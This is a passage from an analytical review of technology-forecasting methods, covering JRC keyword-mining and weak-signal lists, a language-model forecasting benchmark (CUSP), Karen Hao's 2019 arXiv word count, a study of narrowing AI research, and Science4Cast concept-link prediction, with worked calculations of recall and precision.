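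Moro, Joanny and Moretti, in *Emerging technologies in the renewable energy sector*, then checked whether TIM would bring the same keywords to the top. They searched papers and patents from 2012 to 2018 for the name of each sector together with a word such as "novel", "emerging" or "disruptive". This produced 32,691 documents on solar power but only 1,966 on ocean energy. TIM extracted between 3,300 and 130,000 keywords per list and ranked them in two ways:

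- By frequency, the number of documents whose authors chose the term as a keyword.
- By a version of TF-IDF, which favours terms that are rare elsewhere. A term counts 2 in the keyword field, 1 in the title and 0.5 in the abstract.

The main indicator was recall of the experts' technologies within the top 300 keywords, which an analyst can read in about a week.

| Sector | Expert technologies | Top 300, frequency | Top 300, TF-IDF | Top 600, frequency | Top 600, TF-IDF |
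|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 17 | 65% | 59% | 82% | 82% |
| Ocean | 9 | 56% | 67% | 67% | 78% |
| Wind | 16 | 31% | 38% | 44% | 38% |
| Hydropower | 8 | 38% | 25% | 50% | 38% |

Of the 50 technologies, 24 appeared in the top 300 of each ranking. Doubling the number of keywords read raised the number of matches by only 28% on average. Another indicator adds up the ranks of the best-placed 68% of the technologies and adjusts for the number of documents. On this indicator, where lower is better, solar power scored about 48, wind about 400 and hydropower about 1,000.

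Moro and colleagues attribute the differences to vocabulary. Solar researchers use names specific to their field, such as "kesterite" and "dye-sensitised solar cells". The wind and hydropower panels named ideas that people describe in ordinary engineering words, such as load reduction, composite materials and flow regulation. TF-IDF has particular trouble with a technique borrowed from another field, because its name is already common in that field. It does better in ocean energy, where one device may have several names, because it also searches abstracts. Results also depend on how a program handles spelling variants. VOSviewer, a rival program, treated "direct drive" and "direct-drive" as separate terms with three mentions each, while TIM grouped them with other variants for a total of 16.

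Ranking by frequency also did worse on the less mature solar technologies, which is a more serious weakness for a horizon scan. The panel rated 15 of its 17 technologies for readiness, on a scale from 1 for a basic principle to 9 for a system in use. Ranking by frequency found all five technologies rated 4 or higher but missed four of the ten rated 3 or lower, including hot-carrier and ferroelectric solar cells. Dye-sensitised cells, which it did find, ranked third among all solar keywords, so an official would hardly need a scan to notice them.

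Moro and colleagues counted only matches with the panel's list, so their test could show what the software missed but not what the experts missed. Most of the 300 keywords in each sector matched nothing on the list. Some were general terms such as "price" and "maintenance", but others may have been promising technologies that the panel overlooked.

Each expert review took six to eight person-months of work, plus €20,000 to €30,000 for the workshop. With TIM, an analyst could design a search and read the top 300 keywords in under two weeks. Moro and colleagues conclude that, for solar and ocean energy, TIM finds most of what the experts find at about a tenth of the cost.

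### Agreement with experts is not accuracy

That conclusion is useful to someone who wants a cheap substitute for a panel, but it doesn't establish that either the panel or the software can identify technologies that will succeed. If the experts were wrong about a technology, TIM still gained a point for agreeing with them. Measuring accuracy would require waiting some years, then counting how many of the 50 technologies had reached the market and how many successful ones neither the panel nor TIM had named.

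Even as a measure of agreement, the result is hard to interpret. Moro and colleagues acknowledge that experts with other backgrounds might have judged the same technologies differently. No second panel repeated the reviews, so we can't tell whether 24 out of 50 is a poor result or about what two groups of experts would achieve. The experts and TIM were not independent either, because the organisers studied the literature before each workshop and the experts work in the fields whose papers TIM counted.

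The JRC had also chosen the seven-year search window because it gave the highest recall in an earlier study of solar technologies, so the solar score may be somewhat inflated. Wind and hydropower are the fairer test of how TIM would do in a new field, and there it missed most of what the experts named.

A later check would also have to account for the effect of the lists themselves. Moro and colleagues note that the panels' findings informed the officials who design EU research policy, so being listed could have helped a technology get funding.

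### The JRC's weak-signal lists

The JRC has also used its software without a panel to guide it, scanning the whole of science for weak signals. Eulaerts, Joanny and colleagues (2022), in *Weak signals in Science and Technologies in 2021*, describe the procedure. The software extracted 7.9 million concepts from about 11 million papers published between 2015 and 2021, then searched for each concept in papers going back to 1996. It ranked them by an indicator called activeness:

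activeness = documents from the latest years / all documents since 1996

If a concept appears in 40 documents and 34 of them date from the last three years, its activeness is 85%. A misspelling that appeared once, last month, has an activeness of 100%, so the raw list contains many meaningless entries. The team dropped concepts with fewer than five documents, as well as those whose documents had little in common beyond something like a conference name. Analysts then rebuilt the search for each remaining candidate by hand and added patents and EU research projects, which exposed old technologies with new names. Specialists at the European Medicines Agency advised on which medical signals were relevant.

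The process reduced 7.9 million concepts to 93 signals. Software discarded nearly all of the rest, but people decided what officials read. The software flagged numerous signals about neural networks, for example, but the team left them out of the 2021 report.

Lists for three other years appear in reports titled *Weak signals in Science and Technologies* (Eulaerts, Joanny and colleagues, 2019; Eulaerts, Joanny and colleagues, 2021; Eulaerts, Grabowska and Bergamini, 2025).

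| Year covered | Signals | AI subjects on the list |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 256 | Generative adversarial networks, long short-term memory, algorithmic fairness |
| 2020 | 75, plus 4 clusters | Text-to-image synthesis, deepfakes, federated learning, a cluster for all other neural-network signals |
| 2021 | 93 | Few-shot object detection, AI on small devices, AI ethics |
| 2024 | 221 | A separate group for AI and machine learning |

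Some of these choices look good in hindsight. Text-to-image synthesis was on the 2020 list, and the public began using such systems widely in 2022. Long short-term memory, a type of neural network, dates from 1997, but it qualified as a weak signal in 2019 because activeness measures only how recent the papers about a term are, and most papers about it were recent. The 2019 list doesn't include transformers, the network design behind today's language models, although researchers had introduced it two years earlier. This is possibly because "transformer" also means a common piece of electrical equipment, and decades of papers on power grids would have kept the term's activeness low.

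Selected examples can't settle how good the lists are. The 2019 list includes semaglutide, which later became one of the world's best-selling drugs, but US regulators had already approved it for diabetes in 2017. It also includes rovalpituzumab tesirine, a lung-cancer drug that AbbVie abandoned in August 2019, the month the JRC finished its scan. Both had a surge of recent papers, so activeness could not distinguish the successful drug from the abandoned one.

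There appears to be no published hit rate for any of the four lists. This fits Gracia's finding that no public foresight programme publishes an evaluation of its past lists. In 2019 Eulaerts and colleagues planned to consult experts about the signals and to validate the method through conferences and journals. In a follow-up, *Technologies at a very early stage of development*, Joanny, Giraldi and colleagues (2020) assessed how strong Europe was in each of the 256 technologies and found weaknesses in 179. Their assessment is useful for research policy, but it rests on the assumption that the 256 were worth being strong in. In both its 2020 and 2021 reports, the JRC warns that some of the signals may never lead to anything.

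### A conservation scan nine years later

Sutherland began the annual conservation scans, and Wintle and colleagues report that Sutherland's team later examined how each of the 15 issues from the first scan, in 2009, had developed. The team reviewed the evidence on every issue, counted scientific and news articles from before and after 2009, and used the Delphi method to score the change in each issue's importance.

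| Development since 2009 | Issues |
|---|---|
| Clear rise in attention and effects | 5 |
| Moderate | 6 |
| Low | 1 |
| Had not emerged | 3 |

The hit rate is therefore 33% counting only the clear cases and 73% counting the moderate ones too. The five clear cases included microplastic pollution, synthetic meat and the use of mobile devices to collect environmental data.

In 2010 Sutherland's team surveyed 12 conservation organisations about the same issues, which gives some idea of how early the scan was. Of the respondents, 77% had not heard of microplastics, 54% had not heard of synthetic meat and 31% had not heard of mobile sensing. By 2018 awareness of all 15 issues had risen. This is better evidence of early warning than most software evaluations offer, because it shows that many of the intended users didn't already know about the issues.

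The test is still small and lenient. Sutherland led both the scan and the review, and the review had no comparison group of issues that the experts had considered and rejected in 2009. If half of the rejected issues had also developed at least moderately, 73% would be much less impressive. Wintle and colleagues add that nobody has examined which important issues the scan missed, so its recall is unknown. The outcome also counted further attention as well as real effects, and the scan may have created some of that attention, since its lists appear in a leading journal and a British research council has drawn on them in its planning.

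### Testing language models on later science

Keyword counts ignore nearly all of a paper's argument. A language model can also process the argument, so it might forecast later developments better. Eulaerts, Grabowska and Bergamini mention language models as one possible tool for finding emerging technologies, but say they made their own 2024 list using text mining, clustering and publication indicators.

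*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test so far. Its question set, CUSP (Cutoff-conditioned Unseen Scientific Progress), is based on 4,760 scientific events between January 2024 and March 2026. The natural science events came from papers in *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, and the AI events came from lists of popular papers and the leaderboards of widely used benchmarks.

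Every language model has a knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data end, and an event after that date is a forecasting question for that model. Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to turn the abstracts into 17,429 questions, which another model and human reviewers checked. There were four kinds:

- Yes or no: will someone achieve this result by a given date?
- Multiple choice: which of four approaches will achieve it?
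- Free response: propose a method that would solve the problem.
- Date: in which month will the result appear?

One event was the discovery, reported in December 2025, of compounds that strengthened the pain relief of morphine and fentanyl in mice without increasing the drugs' effects on breathing and the heart. When asked whether this would happen by December, GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model with a knowledge cutoff in August 2025, answered no, on the grounds that such a specific finding was unlikely so soon. It also chose the wrong mechanism and predicted the result for November 2029.

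The scores below are for events after each model's cutoff. Chance is 50% for the yes/no questions and 25% for the choice of mechanism.

| Model | Yes/no | Mechanism | Free response, out of 10 | Average error in date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.1% | 79.2% | 5.0 | 9.5 months late |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.6% | 69.9% | 4.0 | 12.6 months late |
| DeepSeek R1 | 48.0% | 58.9% | 4.2 | 15.7 months late |
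| GPT-4o | 51.9% | 53.0% | 3.3 | 35.9 months late |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 52.6% | 46.6% | 3.9 | 25.6 months late |
| Llama 3.3 | 45.3% | 43.4% | 3.5 | 4.9 months late |

The models were good at choosing a mechanism, and the stronger ones were much better than the weaker ones. But they chose from four options that included the correct answer, and were told that one would succeed, whereas people running a horizon scan have no such list. When the models had to propose a method themselves, GPT-5.4 scored about 5 out of 10, and only 3.3 on a component called alignment. Wu and colleagues take the low alignment scores as evidence that the proposals differed from what researchers did. Their scoring rules, however, define alignment as whether a proposal addresses the stated problem, so it is uncertain how far the scores support that reading.

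### What the yes/no questions measure

The yes/no scores suggest that language models have trouble telling real results from altered versions of them, which is a narrower conclusion than that they can't tell whether an advance will happen. For 2,755 of Wu and colleagues' questions, the correct answer is yes because a published paper reported exactly that result. The other 3,656 are altered versions of real results, and the correct answer is no. In the opioid example, the altered question asked about compounds that did not strengthen pain relief, and GPT-5.4 wrongly answered yes.

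The "no" cases are therefore near-copies of successful research projects with a detail changed, not projects that failed, and the answers are based mainly on the original abstracts. A forecaster who sensibly judged every very specific claim unlikely would get all the real results wrong. Horizon scanners usually ask broader questions, such as whether safer opioids are likely within five years, and CUSP doesn't test those. Wu and colleagues limit their findings to single events and leave open whether models can forecast the course of a whole field.

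GPT-5.4 scored about 50% on the yes/no questions about events before its cutoff, which its training data might have covered. That is almost the same as its score on later events, so poor foresight alone can't explain the later score. The model may be bad at telling a precise finding from a slightly altered one.

The models did about as well as answering no every time. Their scores give altered and unaltered questions equal weight to remove any bias towards yes or no, and on that measure always answering no would score 50%. Wu and colleagues point out that this strategy would be right 57% of the time, more often than any of the models, but 57% is the proportion of altered questions and isn't comparable with the models' scores.

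The predicted dates are also late partly because CUSP contains only results that had appeared by March 2026. It leaves out any result that a model predicted for 2025 and that still hasn't arrived, so predictions that were too early are under-represented. For an event after its cutoff, GPT-5.4 could be at most seven months too early, but it could be years too late. Even a well-calibrated forecaster would therefore look late on average. This selection can't easily explain all of the lateness, since GPT-4o was still three years late on average, even though its October 2023 cutoff left more than two years of later events to predict.

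### Adding more text

Wu and colleagues ran a further experiment that bears on whether richer reading helps. They tested models on 500 randomly chosen events in three conditions: without web search, with search limited to material from before the cutoff, and with unrestricted search. The improvement from adding the limited search shows what earlier text can add. The further improvement with unrestricted search comes from later text, which in many cases includes the answer itself.

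Earlier text helped only slightly. On dates, scored from 0 to 1, GPT-5.4 gained 0.07 from a search limited to earlier text and another 0.44 from an unrestricted one. Claude Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 showed a similar pattern. The models' failures explain at most part of the gap between the two searches, because some later events can't be known from any earlier document.

Wu and colleagues gave people the same pre-cutoff material on 100 AI-related events that GPT-4o had received, to find out how much could be known from it.

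| | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| Mechanism | 67.0% | 40.0% |
| Date score, 0 to 1 | 0.65 | 0.54 |

Many of the events had already happened when the people took part, so hindsight may explain some of their advantage over GPT-4o on the yes/no questions. They had instructions to skip anything they recognised, but Wu and colleagues concede that some familiarity may have remained. Someone who works with AI in 2026 knows roughly which ideas succeeded in 2025, even without remembering the paper. The result is therefore only tentative evidence that the earlier documents held enough information to answer most of the questions and that GPT-4o failed to use it. GPT-4o was also among the weakest of the six models at choosing mechanisms, so the comparison is weak evidence of how people would do against GPT-5.4 or anything newer.

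AI supplied 1,141 of the 4,760 events. On average, the six models found it harder to choose the mechanism in AI than in most sciences, scoring 53.4% compared with 63.5% in biology. They found dates much easier in AI, with a date score of 0.481, compared with 0.272 in biology and 0.198 in chemistry. The score falls by a fixed proportion with each month of error, so 0.481 corresponds to a constant error of about 7 months and 0.198 to one of about 16. One likely reason is that some AI questions concern benchmark scores, which rise in frequent, recorded steps, and extending such a trend requires little understanding of the research behind it. On the yes/no questions, the models stayed close to chance in every field, including AI.

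CUSP also includes questions about events that had not yet happened when the models answered. One was about when the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of how well AI agents operate a computer, would reach 83%. The best score in April 2026 was 79.6%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% in May, earlier than any of the models had predicted. Wu and colleagues present this as further evidence that models expect progress too late, but the questions where progress was fastest are bound to be settled first.

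## The 2019 count of words in AI papers that suggested deep learning might end

The questions in CUSP concern single results. In January 2019, the journalist Karen Hao used a much simpler technique, counting words in abstracts, to address the broader question of which methods AI researchers would turn to next. Her MIT Technology Review article, *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next*, suggested that the era of deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers to find patterns in data, might soon end. Nearly eight years later, deep learning remains the basis of the leading AI systems.

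### What the counts showed

Hao downloaded every abstract from 1993 to 18 November 2018 in the artificial-intelligence section of arXiv, a website where researchers share papers, often before peer review. For each year, Hao calculated how many times individual words appeared per 1,000 words and what share of papers mentioned particular methods.

Hao found three trends. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, researchers moved from knowledge-based systems, whose rules people write by hand, to machine learning, in which software derives the rules from data. Among the 100 most common words, "logic", "constraint" and "rule" were among those that declined most, and "data", "network" and "performance" among those that grew most. From the early 2010s, neural networks pulled ahead of four rival methods, including Bayesian networks and support vector machines. Most recently, mentions of reinforcement learning,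 which trains a system through rewards and penalties, had risen quickly.

Hao traces the second and third trends to famous successes. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues at the University of Toronto used deep learning to win an image-recognition contest by more than 10 percentage points. In the other success, DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, beat the world champion. Hao dates this to October 2015, but AlphaGo beat the European champion that month and did not beat Lee Sedol, the world champion in Hao's story, until 2016. By Hao's account, papers surged after the success in both cases, so the counts were a lagging sign of deep learning's rise.

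### Where the suggestion came from

Hao reported no fall in mentions of neural networks or deep learning. The suggestion that deep learning might end came from a reading of AI's history in which a different technique dominated each decade: neural networks in the late 1950s and 1960s, symbolic approaches in the 1970s, knowledge-based systems in the 1980s, Bayesian networks in the 1990s, support vector machines in the 2000s, and neural networks again in the 2010s. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Hao that the 2020s should be no different.

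Hao's data offer little support for this pattern. They begin in 1993, too late to test the first three reigns. For the next two, Hao describes "steady competition" among several methods through the 1990s and 2000s, which does not fit well with one method reigning in each decade. Words linked to knowledge-based systems also gave way only around the turn of the century, well after those systems' supposed reign. The 2010s are the only decade in which the counts clearly show one of the listed techniques dominating. Even if the history is right, six reigns are a small sample for predicting the end of the latest one.

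The article's wording was mostly cautious. Hao wrote that deep learning "could soon be on its way out" and that its era "may soon come to an end", and added that researchers disagreed about what would follow. On the day MIT Technology Review published the article, the subheading was bolder and said that the era "is coming to an end", but by mid-April the version on Hao's page read "may come to an end". Dan Robitzki, a reporter at the technology news site Futurism, went further than either version and wrote of the research community's attention shifting from deep learning, as if the shift had begun.

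Other counts available at the time suggested that deep learning would continue to grow. A month earlier, *The AI Index 2018 Annual Report* (Shoham, Perrault and colleagues, 2018) had reported that papers on neural networks in the Scopus database grew by 3% a year from 2010 to 2014 and by 37% a year from 2014 to 2017. A momentum baseline would have correctly forecast more deep learning.

### What followed

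Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its competitors, are deep neural networks, and MIT Technology Review has changed its view accordingly. TechTarget (2026) reports that the magazine's list of the ten things that matter in AI in 2026 includes "LLMs+", on the grounds that the successor to large language models may be more large language models.

The 2020s aren't over, so a new technique could still take over before 2030. But the period implied by "soon" has passed, and Hao gave no date or probability, so the prediction can't be scored more strictly.

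The trend in reinforcement learning did continue, which counts in favour of Hao's data. The method later became central to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers train these models partly by rewarding correct answers. However, the counts didn't indicate that the main use would be in language models, since the success that had drawn attention to the method was in a board game. Reinforcement learning also didn't replace deep learning, because it is used to train deep neural networks in both AlphaGo and reasoning models. Hao's third trend was therefore partly a continuation of the second.

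Domingos's expectation also looks better if each neural network design counts as a separate technique. In 2017 the leading networks for language were mostly recurrent, meaning that they processed a sentence one word after another. Transformers, which process all the words of a sentence together during training, soon displaced them, a turnover of the kind Domingos described. But the forecast was about deep learning as a whole, which has remained dominant since 2012, so the forecast has been wrong so far.

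### One section of the archive

The name of the arXiv section that Hao used, "Artificial Intelligence", is misleading. According to arXiv's list of subjects, *Computer Science*, the section covers all of AI except vision, robotics, machine learning, multiagent systems and language, which have their own sections. It includes expert systems, theorem proving, knowledge representation and planning, most of which belong to the older traditions that deep learning was displacing.

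The sections Hao left out were also much larger. In August 2018, three months before Hao's cut-off, arXiv listed 263 papers under artificial intelligence (*Authors and titles for August 2018* (2018)) and 669 under machine learning (*Authors and titles for cs.LG in Aug 2018* (2018)). The 2020 figures below come from the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021).

| arXiv section | Papers in 2020 | Share of AI-related papers |
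|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 11,098 | 32.0% |
| Computer vision | 11,001 | 31.7% |
| Language | 5,573 | 16.0% |
| Robotics | 2,571 | 7.4% |
| Artificial intelligence | 1,923 | 5.5% |
| Machine learning (statistics) | 1,818 | 5.2% |
| Neural and evolutionary computing | 743 | 2.1% |

Authors can list a paper in more than one section, so Hao's corpus included some papers from the other sections, but only those their authors had also listed under AI.

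Deep learning papers were concentrated outside arXiv's artificial-intelligence section. *Is AI eating software?*, an analysis by researchers at the British innovation foundation Nesta, used topic models to find 10,674 deep learning papers among 116,730 on arXiv, nearly all of them in computer science. Ten sections held 94.5% of the deep learning papers. In the artificial-intelligence section, deep learning made up no more than a tenth of recent papers, and a brief look at the section's contents suggested a stronger focus on symbolic and probabilistic methods.

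Hao acknowledged that the corpus was only a fraction of the field's work, but it was also unrepresentative. It probably understated how far deep learning had spread, and it may have exaggerated the rise of reinforcement learning, which is more prominent in the section the papers came from than in any other. A broader corpus would have made the suggestion that deep learning might end look less plausible, but couldn't have refuted it, because the suggestion rested on the historical pattern.

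Even within one section, a count can change for reasons unrelated to the research. Shoham and colleagues warn that growth on arXiv doesn't measure growth in a topic, because some of it reflects the site's efforts to attract papers and the habits of the communities that use it. *Authors and titles for 2026* (2026) lists 19,667 papers in the artificial-intelligence section for part of this year, more than Hao found in 25 years. If someone repeated the count today, part of any trend would come from authors' choices about where to list their work.

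### One decisive paper

*Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, appeared on arXiv 17 months before Hao's cut-off. It wasn't in the corpus, because its authors had listed it under language. Including it would have barely changed the count, since it would have been one abstract among more than 16,000. A count gives the same weight to a paper that changes the field as to one that nobody reads. Citations can partly correct for this, but they take time to build up.

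The abstract also reported that the new design translated better than existing systems, took much less time to train, and could run more of its computation in parallel. The last two advantages mattered most later because they made it practical to train far larger models on far more text. Hao's method would have discarded these results and counted words such as "network" and "data", just as it would in the abstract of a paper reporting a tiny improvement. To judge whether progress in deep learning was running out, a forecaster needed to know how well the systems performed and how quickly they were improving.

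### A study that found narrowing

A year and a half after Hao's article, three researchers used the same archive to ask nearly the opposite question: had deep learning become too dominant? Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, first released in 2020, started from all 1.84 million papers on arXiv up to August 2020. They took in four sections: artificial intelligence, neural and evolutionary computing, and the two for machine learning. To find AI papers in the rest of the archive, they compiled a list of typical words for each of these sections and admitted any outside paper that used the words more often than a threshold *k*:

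*k* = ½ · [(*m*(out) + *F* · *s*(out)) + *m*(in)]

Here *m*(in) and *m*(out) are the average numbers of such words in papers inside and outside the section, *s*(out) is the standard deviation outside it, and *F* sets how strict the rule is. They made the rule stricter for the artificial-intelligence section because words such as "agent" and "belief" would otherwise have let in economics papers.

A topic model then grouped the words of the abstracts into 750 topics, of which the researchers discarded 193, mostly for being too general. They measured the diversity of each year's research in three ways. The first, balance, is high when papers are spread evenly over topics. The second, Weitzman diversity, adds up how different the topics are and ignores their size. The third, the Rao-Stirling index, combines the two:

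diversity = Σ *p*(*i*) · *p*(*j*) · *d*(*i*, *j*)

The sum runs over all pairs of topics, and *p* is a topic's share of the research. The distance between two topics, *d*, is small if they often appear in the same papers. If there are only two topics and their distance is 0.8, an even split gives 0.5 · 0.5 · 0.8 = 0.20, and a split of 90 to 10 gives 0.07.

Balance and the Rao-Stirling index both rose strongly after 2012 and then levelled off from 2017, although the number of papers was growing very fast. Weitzman diversity mostly rose and levelled off earlier. The researchers repeated the analysis with a definition of AI based on citations, with a different topic model, and with equal numbers of papers from each year. The results were broadly the same, though some versions showed a decline. "Stagnation" therefore describes the finding better than "narrowing", which the paper's title poses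 as a question.

Klinger and colleagues also found that, in samples of equal size, research involving companies was less diverse than the rest on every measure, and it received about twice as many citations on average. They suggest that companies may be steering the field towards their own interests, but acknowledge that their analysis is descriptive and doesn't establish cause.

They found that topics typical of the neural and evolutionary computing section declined from the 2010s, just as neural networks were becoming dominant in AI. This is probably because researchers in vision and language were developing many of the new techniques and listing them in their own sections. An analyst who counted only the neural and evolutionary computing section could have wrongly concluded that neural networks were fading.

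### The same history, read two ways

Klinger and colleagues had a much better corpus than Hao, but both analyses found that deep learning had become dominant. Hao and Domingos expected researchers to move on from it, as they had from earlier techniques. Klinger and colleagues instead drew on economists who study how technologies become entrenched. Deep learning had benefited from graphics chips developed for video games, and its success attracted money for more data and computing, which made it even more appealing. On this view, deep learning could remain dominant even if a better alternative existed.

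Entrenchment fits the following years better, but Klinger and colleagues had presented it as a risk, not a forecast. They also noted that neglected ideas can return after decades, as the training method behind deep learning had done. Their measures could not show whether concentration was harmful. The OECD's *Is there a narrowing of AI research?*, an essay on the study, acknowledges that concentration might save researchers from wasting effort on dead ends.

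Diversity can level off before a technique stalls or before it improves enormously, so in 2020 a reader could have used the same curve to support either forecast. Choosing between them required evidence beyond the counts, such as whether larger networks kept performing better and whether any rival method was catching up.

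## Networks of AI concepts and the forecasts drawn from them

Hao's suggestion about deep learning did not specify a date. In the forecasting contest Science4Cast, entrants predicted which pairs of AI concepts would be linked by a set date, so every forecast could be checked against later papers.

### From abstracts to a network

*Predicting the Future of AI with AI* (Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues, 2022) describes the network behind the contest. It was built from 143,000 papers from 1992 to 2020 in the same four arXiv sections that formed the core of Klinger and colleagues' corpus. A keyword-extraction program proposed phrases from the titles and abstracts, and the researchers removed by hand those that were not concepts. The remaining 64,719 concepts became the nodes. Two concepts are linked if they appear in the same title or abstract, and the link has the paper's date. By 2020 there were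 about 18 million links.

Some of the nodes are hardly research concepts, and a forecaster learns almost nothing from a new link to one like "experimental result". The ten nodes with the most connections include that one, "real world" and "large scale", as well as "neural network" and "deep learning".

The benchmark task has four steps:

1. Freeze the network one, three or five years before 2021.
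2. Draw 10 million pairs of concepts that have no link at that point.
3. Rank the pairs by the chance that a link will form by 2021.
4. Compare the ranking with the links that did form, using AUC.

In another version, a pair counts only if at least three papers join the two concepts. Entrants in the public competition, held in autumn 2021, had to predict which of a million random pairs with no link at the end of 2017 would have one by the end of 2020. They saw numbered nodes without names, so they couldn't use knowledge of AI and had to forecast from the pattern of past links alone.

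### The winning entry

Lu (2022), in *Predicting Research Trends in Artificial Intelligence with Gradient Boosting Decision Trees*, describes the entry that won. Lu calculated about forty features by hand-written rules. Some describe a single concept, such as how many neighbours (concepts linked to it) it has and how many it gained in the past one, two or three years. Others describe a pair, mainly through the Jaccard index:

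*J* = neighbours the two concepts share / all neighbours of either

If one concept has 30 neighbours, the other has 50, and they share 20, then *J* is 20/60, or 0.33.

Two models turned these features into forecasts. The first, gradient boosting, builds a long series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The second, a graph neural network, describes each concept by combining information from concepts up to three links away, giving recent links slightly more weight. Lu trained both on links that formed between 2011 and 2014, checked them on 2014 to 2017, and blended their scores for the final forecast. In the check, their AUCs were nearly equal, at 0.9029 for boosting and 0.9030 for the graph network, though boosting took five minutes to train and the graph network took 97 minutes.

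The blend reached 0.928 in the competition. Krenn and colleagues later compared ten methods and found, to their surprise, that those with hand-built features did better than those that learned their own from the network. They don't explain why, but Lu's entry suggests some reasons. The five most important features all measured momentum, meaning how many new neighbours a concept had recently gained. A model that receives this number directly has an advantage over one that must work it out from a series of snapshots. Lu also replaced the neighbour counts with ranks. The network was growing so fast that a high count in 2011 would have been ordinary in 2017, whereas a rank means much the same in both years.

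A still simpler method performed almost as well. Moutinho, Coutinho and Buffoni (2022), in *Network-based link prediction of scientific concepts*, noticed that new links mostly joined concepts that were already popular. They scored each pair by adding up the two concepts' past links, which required no training, and then tried several refinements.

| Method | AUC in the competition |
|---|---|
| Shared neighbours | 0.871 |
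| Organisers' neural network | 0.879 |
| Sum of the two concepts' links | 0.897 |
| Sum of links and shared neighbours | 0.914 |
| The same, with links weighted by age | 0.919 |
| Lu's winning blend | 0.928 |

The sum of links did better than the organisers' baseline neural network. With shared neighbours and age weights added, the method came fourth, although Moutinho and colleagues chose the final weights partly by testing them on the competition data. Most of what the best entry could forecast therefore came from knowing which concepts were popular.

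In their 2022 preprint, Krenn and colleagues report an AUC of up to 0.93 for predicting a single new link and above 0.995 for predicting links made at least three times. They call the pattern "quasi-deterministic" and do not explain it, but say that they ran many tests to rule out leaks and duplicated data. One likely reason for the higher score is that two concepts seldom appear together in three papers within a few years unless both are already common. Most random pairs include at least one obscure concept, so they are easy to rank below pairs of common concepts.

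### What an AUC of 0.93 means for precision

Someone choosing topics from the top of the ranking would care more about precision than about the AUC of 0.93, and AUC alone doesn't determine precision. This calculation therefore assumes that 2% of pairs become linked and that scores in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The mean score is 0 for pairs that stay unlinked and *d* for pairs that become linked.

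The difference between a random score from the second curve and one from the first has a mean of *d* and a standard deviation of √2. AUC is the chance that this difference is positive, so

AUC = Φ(*d*/√2)

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal curve below *z*. Since Φ(1.476) is 0.93, *d* is 1.476 · √2, or 2.087.

A threshold placed at *d* catches half of the pairs that become linked. It also catches the share of the other pairs that lies above 2.087, which is 1 − Φ(2.087), or 1.84%. Out of 10,000 pairs, 200 become linked and 9,800 do not, so the threshold catches 100 of the first group and about 181 of the second:

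precision = 100/(100 + 181) ≈ 36%

Nearly two out of three flagged pairs are false alarms, but precision is still 18 times the base rate. Small differences in AUC can also matter. By the same calculation, precision would be only 22% at an AUC of 0.897, the score of the simple sum of links.

The base rate matters even more. Lu counted all 2.09 billion pairs that were unlinked at the end of 2014 and found that only 0.178% had a link three years later, compared with the 1% to 3% given by Krenn and colleagues. At Lu's rate, the threshold in the example would give a precision of about 5%.

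A successor study in materials science, *Predicting New Research Directions in Materials Science using Large Language Models* (Marwitz, Colsmann and colleagues, 2025), gives real counts instead of assumed curves. It used a language model to extract 137,000 concepts from 221,000 abstracts and built a network from them. Of the 2 million unlinked pairs in its test set, only 307 became linked between 2020 and 2022. The best model combined a graph network with information about each concept's meaning and had an AUC of 0.943, higher than Lu's.

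At the standard threshold, this model identified 253 of the 307 links and produced 165,214 false alarms, so about one flagged pair in 650 was correct. This is ten times better than chance. A stricter threshold would have improved the ratio but missed more links. Marwitz and colleagues argue that false alarms are not a problem in themselves, because an untried combination may still be worth trying and scientists will judge the suggestions anyway. This is a fair defence of using the model to find ideas, but it doesn't support using it to predict what researchers will do next.

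The links that the models correctly predicted were also mostly the less surprising ones. Of the 307 new links, 290 joined concepts that already had a neighbour in common, and 17 joined concepts that were further apart. A model based on hand-built network features, similar to the Science4Cast ones, predicted 212 of the 290 but only one of the 17. Adding the meanings of the concepts helped, and the best model predicted five of the 17.

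### Concepts that have no node yet

A forecast of this kind can link two concepts only if both are already on the list. For example, a forecast based on the 2017 network could not have included a link to a concept that researchers first named in 2019, because that concept would have had no node.

Science4Cast hides this problem because its organisers drew up the list of concepts from papers up to 2020. Entrants forecasting from 2017 therefore received nodes for concepts that were not yet linked to any other. Moutinho and colleagues found that about 30% of the competition's pairs included one concept with no links by the end of 2017, and another 3% included two. These figures imply that about 18% of all the concepts had no links by then. In the 2014 data that entrants used for practice, about half of the concepts had none.

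The existence of such a node shows that researchers would soon use the phrase often enough for it to enter the list, which a real forecaster would not know. One team used this information by treating every unlinked concept as about to appear and giving it the average features of concepts that had recently appeared. Krenn and colleagues report that this raised the team's AUC by about 0.02 across its models.

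Links to a concept that has no links yet are harder to forecast, even when the concept is supplied as a node in the network. In *A Method to Predict Semantic Relations on Artificial Intelligence Papers*, Andrades and Ñanculef (2022) scored their competition entry separately on pairs in which exactly one concept had no links. For forecasts from 2014 to 2017, the AUC of their graph network fell from 0.805 on all pairs to 0.775 on these pairs. The AUC of a version of the organisers' baseline fell from 0.732 to 0.654.

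Important advances can also happen between concepts that are already linked. The transformer, for example, came from a new way of using attention in machine translation. Researchers had already combined the two, so there was no missing link to predict, and the concept network did not yet have a node for "transformer" as the name of a neural network design.

### Augur and topics without names

Augur, Salatino's system from the first section, tries to get around the missing node by looking for existing topics that increasingly appear together. *Detection, Analysis, and Prediction of Research Topics with Scientific Knowledge Graphs* (Salatino, Mannocci and Osborne, 2021) summarises the method, and Salatino's thesis gives the details.

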